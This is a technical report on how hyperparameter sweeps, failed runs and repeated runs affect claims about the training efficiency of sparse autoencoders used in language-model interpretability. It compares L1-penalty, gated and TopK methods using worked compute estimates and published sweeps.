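# Hyperparameter Sweeps and Failed Runs in Claims About Sparse Autoencoder Training Efficiency

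## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its training cost is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct a language model's activations from a small number of parts. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of the language model produces for each token (a word or a piece of one). The SAE converts this vector into a much longer one that is almost entirely zeros, then approximates the original from the nonzero entries. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs because the nonzero entries often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as an apostrophe or text in brackets.

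A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions. It may do this by giving each concept its own direction and relying on only a few concepts being present at a time. If so, the concepts should be recoverable with a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are needed for any one activation. An SAE learns such a dictionary without labels.

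Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes a good deal of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which accompanied a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, says the high cost of training a full set of them limits research outside industry. Papers on new training methods therefore tend to claim efficiency gains, and it matters a great deal whether the gain is in the successful run alone or in all the runs it took to produce it.

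### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ entries. An SAE with $M$ hidden units has an encoder and a decoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in the general form

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the long, mostly zero vector and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The activation function $\sigma$ determines which entries stay nonzero. Early SAEs used the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero; the TopK and JumpReLU methods replace it with stricter filters. $M$ is normally much larger than $d$. Cunningham and colleagues worked with activations of 512 and 1,024 entries, and in one experiment used twice as many hidden units as entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million hidden units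 on GPT-4.

A latent is one hidden unit of the autoencoder. Its column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its value. Many papers call latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues usefully distinguish the two. A feature is a concept that the language model represents, and a latent may or may not capture a feature.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

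$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. $S$ penalizes latent activity, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. With $\lambda$ at zero and enough latents, a ReLU network could copy its input by using many latents at once. Some methods include the last term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

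Early SAEs used the sum of the latents' sizes (the L1 norm) for $S$, as a stand-in for the number of non-zero latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. This makes $\lambda$ awkward to choose. A researcher who wants about 50 active latents per token can't set that number directly, so she picks a $\lambda$, trains, and checks how many latents are active. Gao and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training) "that needs to be tuned". TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a set number, $k$, of the largest latents.

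The L0 of an SAE is the average number of active latents per token. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Dead latents still use compute during training because the encoder calculates a value for every latent. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive, so the compute per live latent was nearly three times what the nominal size suggests.

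Sparser SAEs generally reconstruct activations less accurately, so researchers rarely compare SAEs by one number. They draw a sparsity–reconstruction curve, with L0 on one axis and a measure of error on the other. Lieberum and colleagues fix the dictionary size, train SAEs at several values of $\lambda$ and plot one point for each. They measure error mainly as the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Each point on the curve requires a complete training run. To compare methods at an L0 of exactly 128, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between points for every method except TopK, because the others cannot be set to an exact L0.

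A lower curve also doesn't guarantee a more useful SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation, but would be of no interest. Any statement about training cost needs a target for the SAE to reach, and the choice of target is open to dispute.

### What "efficient" can refer to

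Some efficiency claims concern the compute used in a single training step, which doesn't depend on how many SAEs a project trains. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make such a claim for JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. A JumpReLU step takes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't need the partial sort that TopK uses to find its largest latents. In their own experiments, they replaced that sort with an approximate method that was much faster and gave similar results, so TopK's disadvantage is probably smaller in practice. Gao and colleagues report that code that skips the zeros can in theory cut the compute of a TopK step by up to a factor of six, while their auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents adds about 10%.

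The compute used by a finished run also depends on the number of steps, and therefore on when training stops. Gao and colleagues trained some SAEs to convergence and others only to the point that made the best use of a fixed compute budget. For GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$. Doubling the number of latents, $M$, therefore takes about 1.5 times the tokens and, if compute per token also doubles, about three times the compute. The best learning rate for convergence was about four times smaller than the best one for a fixed compute budget, so a sweep under one stopping rule does not find the best learning rate for the other.

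*Survey of Optimizers* (2026), which covers training methods in general, expresses a claimed speedup as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs. The resource may be tokens, steps, arithmetic operations or seconds, and the baseline may use hyperparameters borrowed from elsewhere. The ratio leaves out the resources spent searching for good hyperparameters unless someone explicitly includes them.

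The cost of the whole project includes the hyperparameter search, failed runs and repeated runs. Gao and colleagues' case for TopK is partly about project cost, since they argue that setting L0 directly simplifies tuning and speeds up iteration. A method can lower project cost even if each training step is slower, or the reverse.

### Counting every run

Leaving aside storage and people's time, the compute of an SAE project is

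$$C_{project} = C_{act} + \sum_{r=1}^{R} T_r\,c_r ,$$

where $C_{act}$ is the cost of running the language model to generate activations, $R$ is the number of runs, $T_r$ is the number of tokens that run $r$ consumed, and $c_r$ is the cost of SAE training per token in that run. A run that diverges halfway adds the tokens it used up to that point. A repeat with a new random seed adds as much as the original.

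Suppose a project trains one SAE for each of 20 configurations, where a configuration is one setting of all the hyperparameters. Each run takes 3 units of compute to generate the activations and 1 to train the SAE on them. Regenerating the activations for every run uses $20 \times (3+1) = 80$ units in total, while generating them once and sharing them among the runs uses $3 + 20 \times 1 = 23$. A paper that reports only the compute for its successful run would report 4 units in either case. Twenty configurations is a plausible number because Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five values of $\lambda$ for their ReLU baseline, which makes 20 combinations before any other setting varies.

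The same arithmetic shows what an improvement is worth:

| Illustrative project | Activations regenerated for each run | Activations shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 configurations | 80 | 23 |
| 5 configurations | 20 | 8 |
| 20 configurations, SAE training at half the cost | 70 | 13 |

A method that needs only 5 configurations saves 75% of the total compute when the project regenerates its activations and 65% when it shares them. Halving the compute for SAE training helps much more when activations are shared, saving 43% rather than 12.5%, because the language model no longer accounts for most of the total. Sharing is realistic for anyone with enough disk space. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for weeks costs far less than generating them again.

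Tuning cost is the compute used for runs whose results a paper doesn't report or release. If a team sweeps five values of $\lambda$ and publishes all five points as a curve, those five runs should count as results, and only the extra runs it did to try other learning rates at each point should count as tuning.

### How the tuning budget changes the winner

Researchers in other parts of machine learning worked on this problem before SAEs for language models existed. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the score one can expect from the best of $n$ runs, for every $n$ up to the number actually performed. Suppose each run draws its hyperparameters at random, independently of the others, and obtains a score $V$. The best of $n$ runs is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is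 then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\bigr].$$

This can reverse a ranking, as in a hypothetical comparison of two methods. Half of Method A's configurations score 0.70 and the other half score 0.74. One in five of Method B's configurations scores 0.80, and the rest fail and score 0.60. The formula gives $0.74 - 0.04 \times 0.5^n$ for A and $0.80 - 0.20 \times 0.8^n$ for B.

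| Runs ($n$) | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.739 | 0.734 |
| 6 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| 20 | 0.740 | 0.798 |

Method A is better for up to five runs, and method B is better from six onwards. A paper that reported only the best of 20 runs would most likely show B ahead by 0.80 to 0.74, and a reader with enough compute for three runs would wrongly choose B. If a run of B takes twice as much compute as a run of A, the point where B overtakes A moves from the compute of 6 runs of A to that of 12.

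An SAE's score has to be something like reconstruction error at a chosen L0, so a run that lands at 90 active latents when the target was 50 has no score at the target, however well it reconstructs. If only a quarter of the values of $\lambda$ in a sweep land close enough, 20 runs yield about 5 usable trials, which moves the sweep from the last row of the table above to the row for $n = 5$. Fixing the number of active latents could save runs most directly by avoiding this loss. It would not reduce the runs needed to tune the learning rate, and the number of active latents would still have to be chosen.

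Dodge and colleagues found in experiments that the best method can change as the tuning budget grows. On a sentiment task with five classes, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets under 10 trials, and the network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. Counting trials favors the network, because one of its runs took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while one logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. In another comparison, which measured the budget in time, the best of three word representations changed twice between two hours and ten days.

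They also estimated how much tuning it would take to match published scores. Random search needed about 55 trials and 18 GPU-days in expectation to match the reported result of BiDAF, a question-answering model. The original paper mentioned neither figure. BiDAF's developers may well have needed less if they tuned by hand with good intuitions. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameters and 10% gave the number of trials.

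The estimates need care when there are few runs, as there tend to be with SAEs. Dodge and colleagues apply the formula by replacing the unknown probabilities with the frequencies among the $N$ available runs. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the result is too low on average for any $n$ above 1, unless all runs score the same. With five runs and $n = 5$, for example, the estimate is equivalent to drawing five times with replacement. About a third of the time, those five draws miss the best run, although a team that trained five SAEs would certainly keep the best one. Tang and colleagues correct this by drawing without replacement. In one of their simulations, with samples of 25 trials, the bias was enough to make the weaker of two text classifiers appear better.

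An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared the same two kinds of classifier using different samples of 25 trials, one classifier's estimated curve overtook the other's in some samples but not in others. The paper provides confidence bands and recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial when the models differ in size. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) gets more information from the search results by fitting a parametric form to them. In one comparison using 48 trials, bands without that assumption became uninformative after 8 trials, while the fitted bands extended beyond 48. Even with these tools, an SAE comparison based on a handful of configurations per method can support only weak conclusions.

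Researchers disagree about how to make a comparison fair. One approach is to count the tuning budget and hold it equal. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, did this for optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. They treated an optimizer as an update rule together with a distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters, and measured what random search achieved at each budget. Over nine tasks, the popular optimizer Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to perform best at every budget they tried. On the classification tasks, tuning Adam's remaining settings as well gave worse average results up to a budget of 16 trials, but improved results on some tasks at larger budgets.

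The other answer is to tune every method until it stops improving and then compare the finished runs. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* for AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and ten rivals. Published papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was only about 1.1 times. They counted the tokens a finished run needs to reach a given loss, which allows a fair comparison of finished runs but doesn't measure which optimizer takes less compute to tune.

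Even a careful count of tuning compute leaves out some earlier work. Teja S and colleagues fitted their hyperparameter distributions to the results of a preliminary search over the benchmark tasks, but excluded that search from the scores, arguing that others can reuse the distributions. Dodge and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience helped narrow the range of settings for a familiar method. An SAE team that copies its learning rate and $\lambda$ from an earlier paper and trains once has no tuning compute of its own to report, although its run depends on the earlier team's sweep.

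## L1 penalties: sweeping a coefficient that sets sparsity indirectly

With an L1 penalty, the L0 of an SAE depends on λ, but also on the scale of the activations, the layer they come from, the width of the SAE and the length of training. A researcher who copies λ from a project that differs in any of these can end up with an L0 several times too high or too low. Early SAE projects therefore trained sets of SAEs at different values of λ, and reported little about how much compute this took.

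### What the penalty does to a latent

The L1 norm has a usable gradient, unlike a count of active latents. This gradient is the same size for every positive activation, so it can push weak latents all the way to zero.

Unfortunately it pushes the strong ones down as well. Suppose an activation lies along a single decoder direction of length 1, with strength $a$, and one latent with value $f$ has to reconstruct it. The loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the value that minimizes it is

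$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With a strength of $a = 1$ and an L1 coefficient of $\lambda = 1$, the latent takes the value 1/2, although 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example to illustrate shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active latents. At the same λ, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. So λ sets both the cutoff below which latents switch off and the amount subtracted from the rest. Raising λ to get a sparser SAE makes the surviving latents less accurate.

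The gated SAE in the same paper separates the two effects. One part of its encoder selects which latents are active, another estimates their values, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached comparable reconstruction with about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs. A training step takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents in the comparison. In their experience, total training time rises by much less, because most of that time is spent generating activations or reading them from disk. Gating improves the finished SAEs but doesn't remove the search over λ, which they still had to vary to draw each curve.

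Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. If the column lengths were free to grow, training could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero and λ no longer controlled anything. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder column at a fixed length, as did Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE project at the AI company Anthropic. The Anthropic team first reset the lengths after every training step, which created a mismatch with the gradients that the Adam optimizer was using. Removing the part of each gradient that would change a column's length gave a small but real improvement in the loss.

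Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April of that year, describe a different solution. The decoder columns can take any length, but the length enters the penalty:

$$S = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert_2 .$$

Halving a latent and doubling its column now leaves the penalty unchanged. The team believed this was the most important change to its training recipe since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

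### Why λ does not determine L0 in advance

The cutoff in the one-latent example gives a rough formula for L0. If the decoder directions were all at right angles to one another, and $a_i(x)$ were the strength of direction $i$ in activation $x$, then

$$L0(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\#\{\,i : a_i(x) > \lambda/2\,\}\right].$$

Evaluating this formula before training would require knowing how strengths are distributed along directions the SAE hasn't learned yet. The formula is also only an approximation, because an SAE has more latents than its input has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles.

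The λ needed for a given L0 depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation becomes ten times larger, so does every strength, and λ has to be ten times larger to give the same L0. The λ needed also depends on how a team computes the squared error. Bricken and colleagues average it over the entries of the activation, whereas the formula used so far sums over them. For an activation with 512 entries, a λ of 0.008 under averaging is equivalent to about 4.1 under summing. A published λ therefore means little without the exact loss and the normalization of the data.

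To make λ mean the same thing for language models of different sizes, Anthropic corrected for scale by multiplying each dataset by a constant, so that the average length of an activation equals the square root of its number of entries. The team's results on small models show how far this works. All nine SAEs had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps. Six used activations from MLP layers, the blocks of neurons inside a transformer, and three used the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. The values in the last column are estimates, interpolated between the two nearest runs on logarithmic axes.

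| Activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 | Estimated λ for L0 = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 | 6.4 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

At λ = 2 the highest L0 is more than three times the lowest, even after rescaling. The effect of changing λ also varies. Multiplying it by five divides L0 by five in the one-layer model and by about ten in the MLP of the four-layer model. None of the nine runs would suit a team that wanted an L0 of 50 and would accept anything from 40 to 60. The estimates in the last column would probably get much closer to that target, but each takes two runs to make and a third to check.

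Width and training time also affect L0. Anthropic reports cases in which training half as many latents for twice as long, which uses the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This is likely because a latent with a value of 0.001 counts fully towards L0 but adds almost nothing to the L1 norm, so the number of barely active latents can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

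The evidence on learning rates is weaker. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an informal post about SAEs for a one-layer model, runs with lower learning rates appeared to settle at a higher L0 without reconstructing any better. The author had stopped those runs early and wasn't sure of the result. If the result holds, a team that tunes the learning rate after choosing λ will see L0 drift from its target and have to adjust λ again. Some later methods avoid this by adjusting λ automatically during the run.

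### A sweep with no best value

Cunningham and colleagues provide the clearest early example of a sweep over λ, which they call α. They trained SAEs at a range of values and plotted the average number of active latents (L0) against the share of variance that the reconstruction did not explain. The curves were consistently smooth, with no "knee" to mark a natural stopping point. A knee might appear if, for example, activations consisted of about 20 strong components and some noise, because the error would then fall quickly up to an L0 of 20 and slowly after that.

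Cunningham and colleagues take the smoothness as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but add that confirming this would require many more experiments. Their caution seems right, because some tokens may involve 5 concepts and others 50, and averaging over them would give a smooth curve even if each token had a single correct decomposition.

In either case, the sweep shows the available options but not which one to choose. The curve gives no reason to prefer the value of 0.00086 that Cunningham and colleagues used for their main interpretability comparison over nearby values, and more runs would only draw the curve more finely. In a learning-rate sweep at a fixed λ, researchers can look for the lowest loss, but a sweep over λ needs an outside criterion, such as how well people can interpret the latents. Checking that criterion takes further work.

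Each run made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations and finished in under an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a total time for the sweep, but ten values of λ would have taken less than 10 GPU-hours, and ten values for each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two main models, less than 60. A group with one graphics card could repeat that in a few days. Sweeping λ this way takes far more compute when a single run lasts weeks on many processors.

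### What Anthropic swept and what it fixed

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer partly because small dictionaries take little compute to train, which speeds up hyperparameter optimization. They published the latents of 90 dictionaries of varying width and λ, and focused their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 latents. Their standard run took a million steps and used about 8 billion activations. If all 90 dictionaries followed that recipe, training the published set alone used some 740 billion activations, 90 times as many as the featured dictionary.

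Under this report's definition of tuning cost, those 90 runs count mostly as results, since readers can inspect them. Bricken and colleagues also tried several learning rates with different numbers of steps, and found that lower learning rates gave a lower loss and more genuine-looking latents, provided training went on long enough. The list of author contributions includes the remark that it is "hard for the other authors to communicate just how much work" two colleagues put into iterating on algorithms and hyperparameters. The description of the sweeps doesn't give the number of runs or the total compute.

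The team also had trouble finding a single measure of quality to optimize. It tried one based on the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with hundreds of active latents scored better than much sparser ones. The team ended up relying on a mixture of manual inspection, reconstruction error, how often latents fired, and toy problems with known answers. A count of GPU-hours would therefore leave out the human judgement involved in the search.

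By April 2024 Anthropic had a more systematic procedure, which fixed λ at 5 and used the training loss, squared error plus five times the L1 term, as a stand-in for quality. Because λ was fixed, losses were comparable across runs, and the team could fit scaling laws, which describe how the best achievable loss and the best settings change with compute. The first study used a four-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents.

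The compute for SAE training, $C$, is proportional to the number of latents $M$ times the number of steps $T$, so if the best $M$ grows as $C^{p}$, the best $T$ must grow as $C^{1-p}$. Templeton and colleagues swept $M$ and $T$ and found the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. At the budgets they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so $p$ was a little over one half. They then swept the learning rate at several of these best combinations. The best rate fell roughly as a power of compute, and they extended that trend to choose rates for the larger runs.

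| Setting | How Templeton and colleagues handled it |
|---|---|
| Number of latents and training steps | Swept together; the scaling law set the number of steps for the largest SAE |
| Learning rate | Fixed in the first sweep, then swept and extrapolated, with a final sweep over a narrow range |
| Batch size and optimizer settings | Fixed during the sweeps |
| λ | Fixed at 5 |

The sparsity coefficient is the one setting that this procedure can't tune, because changing λ changes the loss itself. Losses at λ = 5 and λ = 10 are therefore not comparable, and the SAE with the lower loss isn't necessarily better. Anthropic says it selected the coefficients that gave the most useful latents for later analysis. Templeton and colleagues had found that a low loss at λ = 5 tended to go with interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this measure was optimal and thought other coefficients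 might well be better. They did not aim for a particular L0, and report only that it was below 300 for all three SAEs.

Extrapolating from small runs could save a lot of compute. Fitting trends with 50 runs that each use 1% of the final run's compute adds half a final run, while trying three learning rates at full size adds two. It isn't clear whether the narrow learning-rate sweep for Claude 3 Sonnet used small runs or full-size ones. If Templeton and colleagues ran it at full size, each additional rate took as much compute as the SAE they kept. They don't report the number of runs in their sweeps or the compute used, and they left the units off some plots because the model is proprietary. An outside group can copy the method but can't tell from the paper what share of the total compute it used.

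Extrapolation is also riskier than a direct sweep. Anthropic warns that the trends probably vary with the model and the layer, and that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps might change them. It also warns that a low loss may stop indicating useful latents at large enough scale. The biggest dictionary, for instance, had a large share of dead latents despite its low loss. Small groups may find the defaults in the April notes more practical: λ = 5, a learning rate of 0.00005 and 200,000 steps. Anyone who rescales the data in the same way can start from these and skip much of the search, although the L0 values in the table show that λ will usually still need adjusting.

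### Rankings from small budgets

The experiments in the post on one-layer models used far less compute than those of Bricken and colleagues. Most runs trained on about 245 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth as many. The post ranks five parts of the training recipe from most to least important: SAE width, resampling (restarting dead latents during training), short learning-rate warm-ups, the learning rate itself, and shuffling the data. It tested λ at 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016, but averaged the squared error over the input entries, so these values are not on the same scale as Anthropic's 5.

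Some of the ranking looks solid. For example, resampling produced a jump in reconstruction quality in almost every run. The learning rate's low ranking is much less secure. Bricken and colleagues found that lower rates do better when training lasts long enough, so comparing runs that stop early favors higher rates. The author acknowledges this bias in the learning-rate runs, which ended especially early. The post's best learning rate may be right for 245 million tokens but wrong for 8 billion.

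To the author's surprise, three SAEs trained without shuffling did better than three trained with all the recommended settings, although Anthropic considers shuffling important. Each method was trained at only three values of λ, all within a factor of two, so each has three points on its sparsity–reconstruction curve. The two methods won't generally land on the same L0 values, so comparing them requires interpolating between these points, and a different random seed could move any of them. The author reasonably declined to recommend that others stop shuffling.

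In another informal comparison, on a small transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves, the researcher did far more runs for the new methods than for the L1 baseline. The score was how many of 180 facts about the board, such as a given square holding an opponent's piece, could each be reliably detected by a single latent. The researcher lacked the resources for a large sweep, so they chose settings for the new methods by educated guesses, usually training 8 to 16 SAEs in a batch and repeating until the results seemed close to a local optimum. They ran the L1 baseline once, with a λ of 0.077 taken from an earlier project's sweep.

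That run found 29 facts. The best SAE with ordinary TopK found 34, and one with a smoothed version of the L0 count found 38. A "leaky" TopK, which reduces the weaker latents without setting them to zero, reached 45, and a related method that chooses the number of strong latents separately for each input reached 43. But the earlier project had found 33 with the same L1 method and the same λ. Two runs that differ by 4 suggest, very roughly, a standard deviation of about 3. If scores are normally distributed with that spread, the best of 16 runs should be about 5 above the average through selection alone. Sixteen L1 runs might then have produced a best score of around 36, which is above ordinary TopK's 34, close to the smoothed count's 38, and well below 43 and 45. The researcher concluded that all three methods that scored 38 or more performed significantly better than L1, but 38 is too close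 to 36 to support that for the smoothed count. The post does present the experiments as a search for methods that deserve further study, not as strong evidence for replacing L1.

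## OpenAI's TopK autoencoders: the tuning removed and the tuning that remained

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced λ with k, which directly sets the number of active latents. They took the TopK activation function from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Researchers still have to choose k, the learning rate, and the measures against dead latents.

### How TopK fixes L0

A TopK SAE processes each token as follows:

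1. The encoder subtracts a learned bias $b_{pre}$ from the activation and computes a score for every latent.
2. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and replaces the others with zero.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the $k$ surviving latents, each multiplied by its score, and adds $b_{pre}$ back.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the squared error, with no sparsity penalty.

In symbols,

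$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose six latents have scores of 3.1, 2.2, 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. With $k=2$, TopK keeps 3.1 and 2.2, whereas a ReLU would keep all five positive scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which two latents TopK keeps. L0 therefore stays at k whatever the scale of the activations, the width of the SAE or the length of training. It falls below k only when a token has fewer than k positive scores, because OpenAI's code also applies a ReLU, but this almost never happens at reasonable values of k.

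Gao and colleagues claim that TopK allows "setting the L0 directly, as opposed to tuning an L1 coefficient", and that this enables "simpler model comparison and rapid iteration". They don't estimate how many runs it saves.

Fixing k also makes runs easier to compare. Two TopK runs with the same k and different learning rates have the same L0, so they can be compared directly by squared error. Two L1 runs with the same λ may end up at different L0 values, and then a lower error may only mean that more latents are active. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a study of image models, swept five learning rates and five L1 coefficients and compared the SAEs by their reconstruction error on held-out data. This criterion tends to favor the smallest coefficient in the sweep, because a weaker penalty normally lowers the error by leaving more latents active. It would have been a sensible way to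 choose the learning rate if k had been fixed.

Dropping the penalty also removes shrinkage. To test this, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and each SAE's selection of latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a small synthetic model and found an average increase of 22.5% for L1 and almost no change for TopK. A researcher can therefore vary k without also changing how much the latents' values shrink.

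### Adding up the baseline grids

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three methods that need a sparsity coefficient: ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, gated SAEs, and ProLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. The threshold has no useful gradient, so they tried two substitute gradients for ProLU, a straight-through estimator and one that imitates the gradient of a ReLU.

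OpenAI lists the settings it swept for these baselines on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The lower figures in the table assume one resampling period for ReLU and one gradient for ProLU, and the upper figures assume both periods and both gradients.

| Baseline | Learning rates × L1 coefficients | Also tried | Possible runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 × 5 | 2 resampling periods | 20–40 | 51.2 billion | 1.0–2.0 trillion |
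| Gated | 3 × 5 | – | 15 | 38.4 billion | 0.6 trillion |
| ProLU | 3 × 6 | 2 gradients | 18–36 | 38.4 billion | 0.7–1.4 trillion |
| All three | | | 53–91 | | 2.3–4.0 trillion |

The ReLU SAEs trained for "8 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens", and the other two kinds for 6 epochs. This could mean 6.4 billion tokens per epoch or 6.4 billion per run. The resampling schedule suggests 6.4 billion per epoch. Each step used 131,072 tokens, and the shorter of the two resampling periods was 12,500 steps, so resampling four times would take about 6.6 billion tokens, which is more than 6.4 billion. If 6.4 billion was the total per run, all three baselines together would have used only 0.3 to 0.6 trillion tokens.

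The number of runs is also uncertain. The lists look like full grids, but Gao and colleagues don't say they ran every combination. They may have compared the resampling periods on just a few SAEs. On the other hand, they compared the methods at more than one dictionary size, including 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and repeating the sweeps at each size would multiply the totals. They also ran similar sweeps on GPT-4.

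A few trillion tokens is less compute than it sounds, because compute also depends on the number of latents. The largest TopK SAE trained on only 40 billion tokens from GPT-4, but it had 16 million latents, nearly 500 times as many as the baselines with 32,768. Most of the baseline compute was also needed only for the comparison, so a team that simply adopts TopK doesn't have to repeat it.

The grids show that the baselines had a real chance to do well. But the comparison has no matching list for the TopK SAEs, so readers can't check whether every method had the same tuning budget. This matters most where the results were close. At 32,768 latents and a given L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU, but about as well as gated SAEs. The main arguments for TopK over gated SAEs at that size are therefore its direct control of L0 and its simpler architecture.

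ProLU also provides an extreme example of coefficients failing to produce the L0 a researcher wants. With the straight-through estimator, every SAE had an L0 below 25, even at the smallest coefficients. A researcher who wanted 128 active latents could have trained all 18 combinations without getting a usable SAE.

### One SAE or a whole curve

TopK's savings depend on whether a project needs one SAE or several at different sparsity levels. Suppose a team considers four learning rates and, if sparsity has to vary, five sparsity levels. It can train every combination or tune one setting at a time.

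| Goal | Method | Runs, every combination | Runs, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE at a chosen L0 | L1 | 20 | 6 |
| One SAE at a chosen L0 | TopK | 4 | 4 |
| A curve with five points | L1 | 20 | 8 |
| A curve with five points | TopK | 20 | 8 |

For one SAE, TopK removes the search over λ, which saves 16 of the 20 runs in a full grid. But a careful L1 team could use only six runs. It could choose the learning rate with four runs at one value of λ, train a fifth SAE at another value, and interpolate between the two to set λ for a sixth. TopK would then save only two runs. At 51.2 billion tokens per run, TopK saves about 820 billion tokens compared with the full grid and 100 billion compared with the six-run plan. That plan is somewhat optimistic, since it assumes that the interpolated λ is close enough to the target and that the best learning rate stays the same.

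Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a method that keeps an L1 penalty and concede that tuning its coefficient is less direct than fixing k. They still got fairly close to their targets on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, reaching L0 values of 34.5, 68.8 and 125.8 when they aimed for about 32, 64 and 128. Other L1 projects still sweep both the learning rate and λ. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried six values of one and four of the other for each of its settings. A full grid would mean 24 runs per setting, each on 100 million examples.

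TopK saves no runs when a team plots a curve, because the team has to train an SAE at each k just as it would at each λ. But TopK lets the team choose exactly where the points fall, such as 32, 64 and 128, while a team using L1 might get 41, 75 and 190 and have to estimate the values in between.

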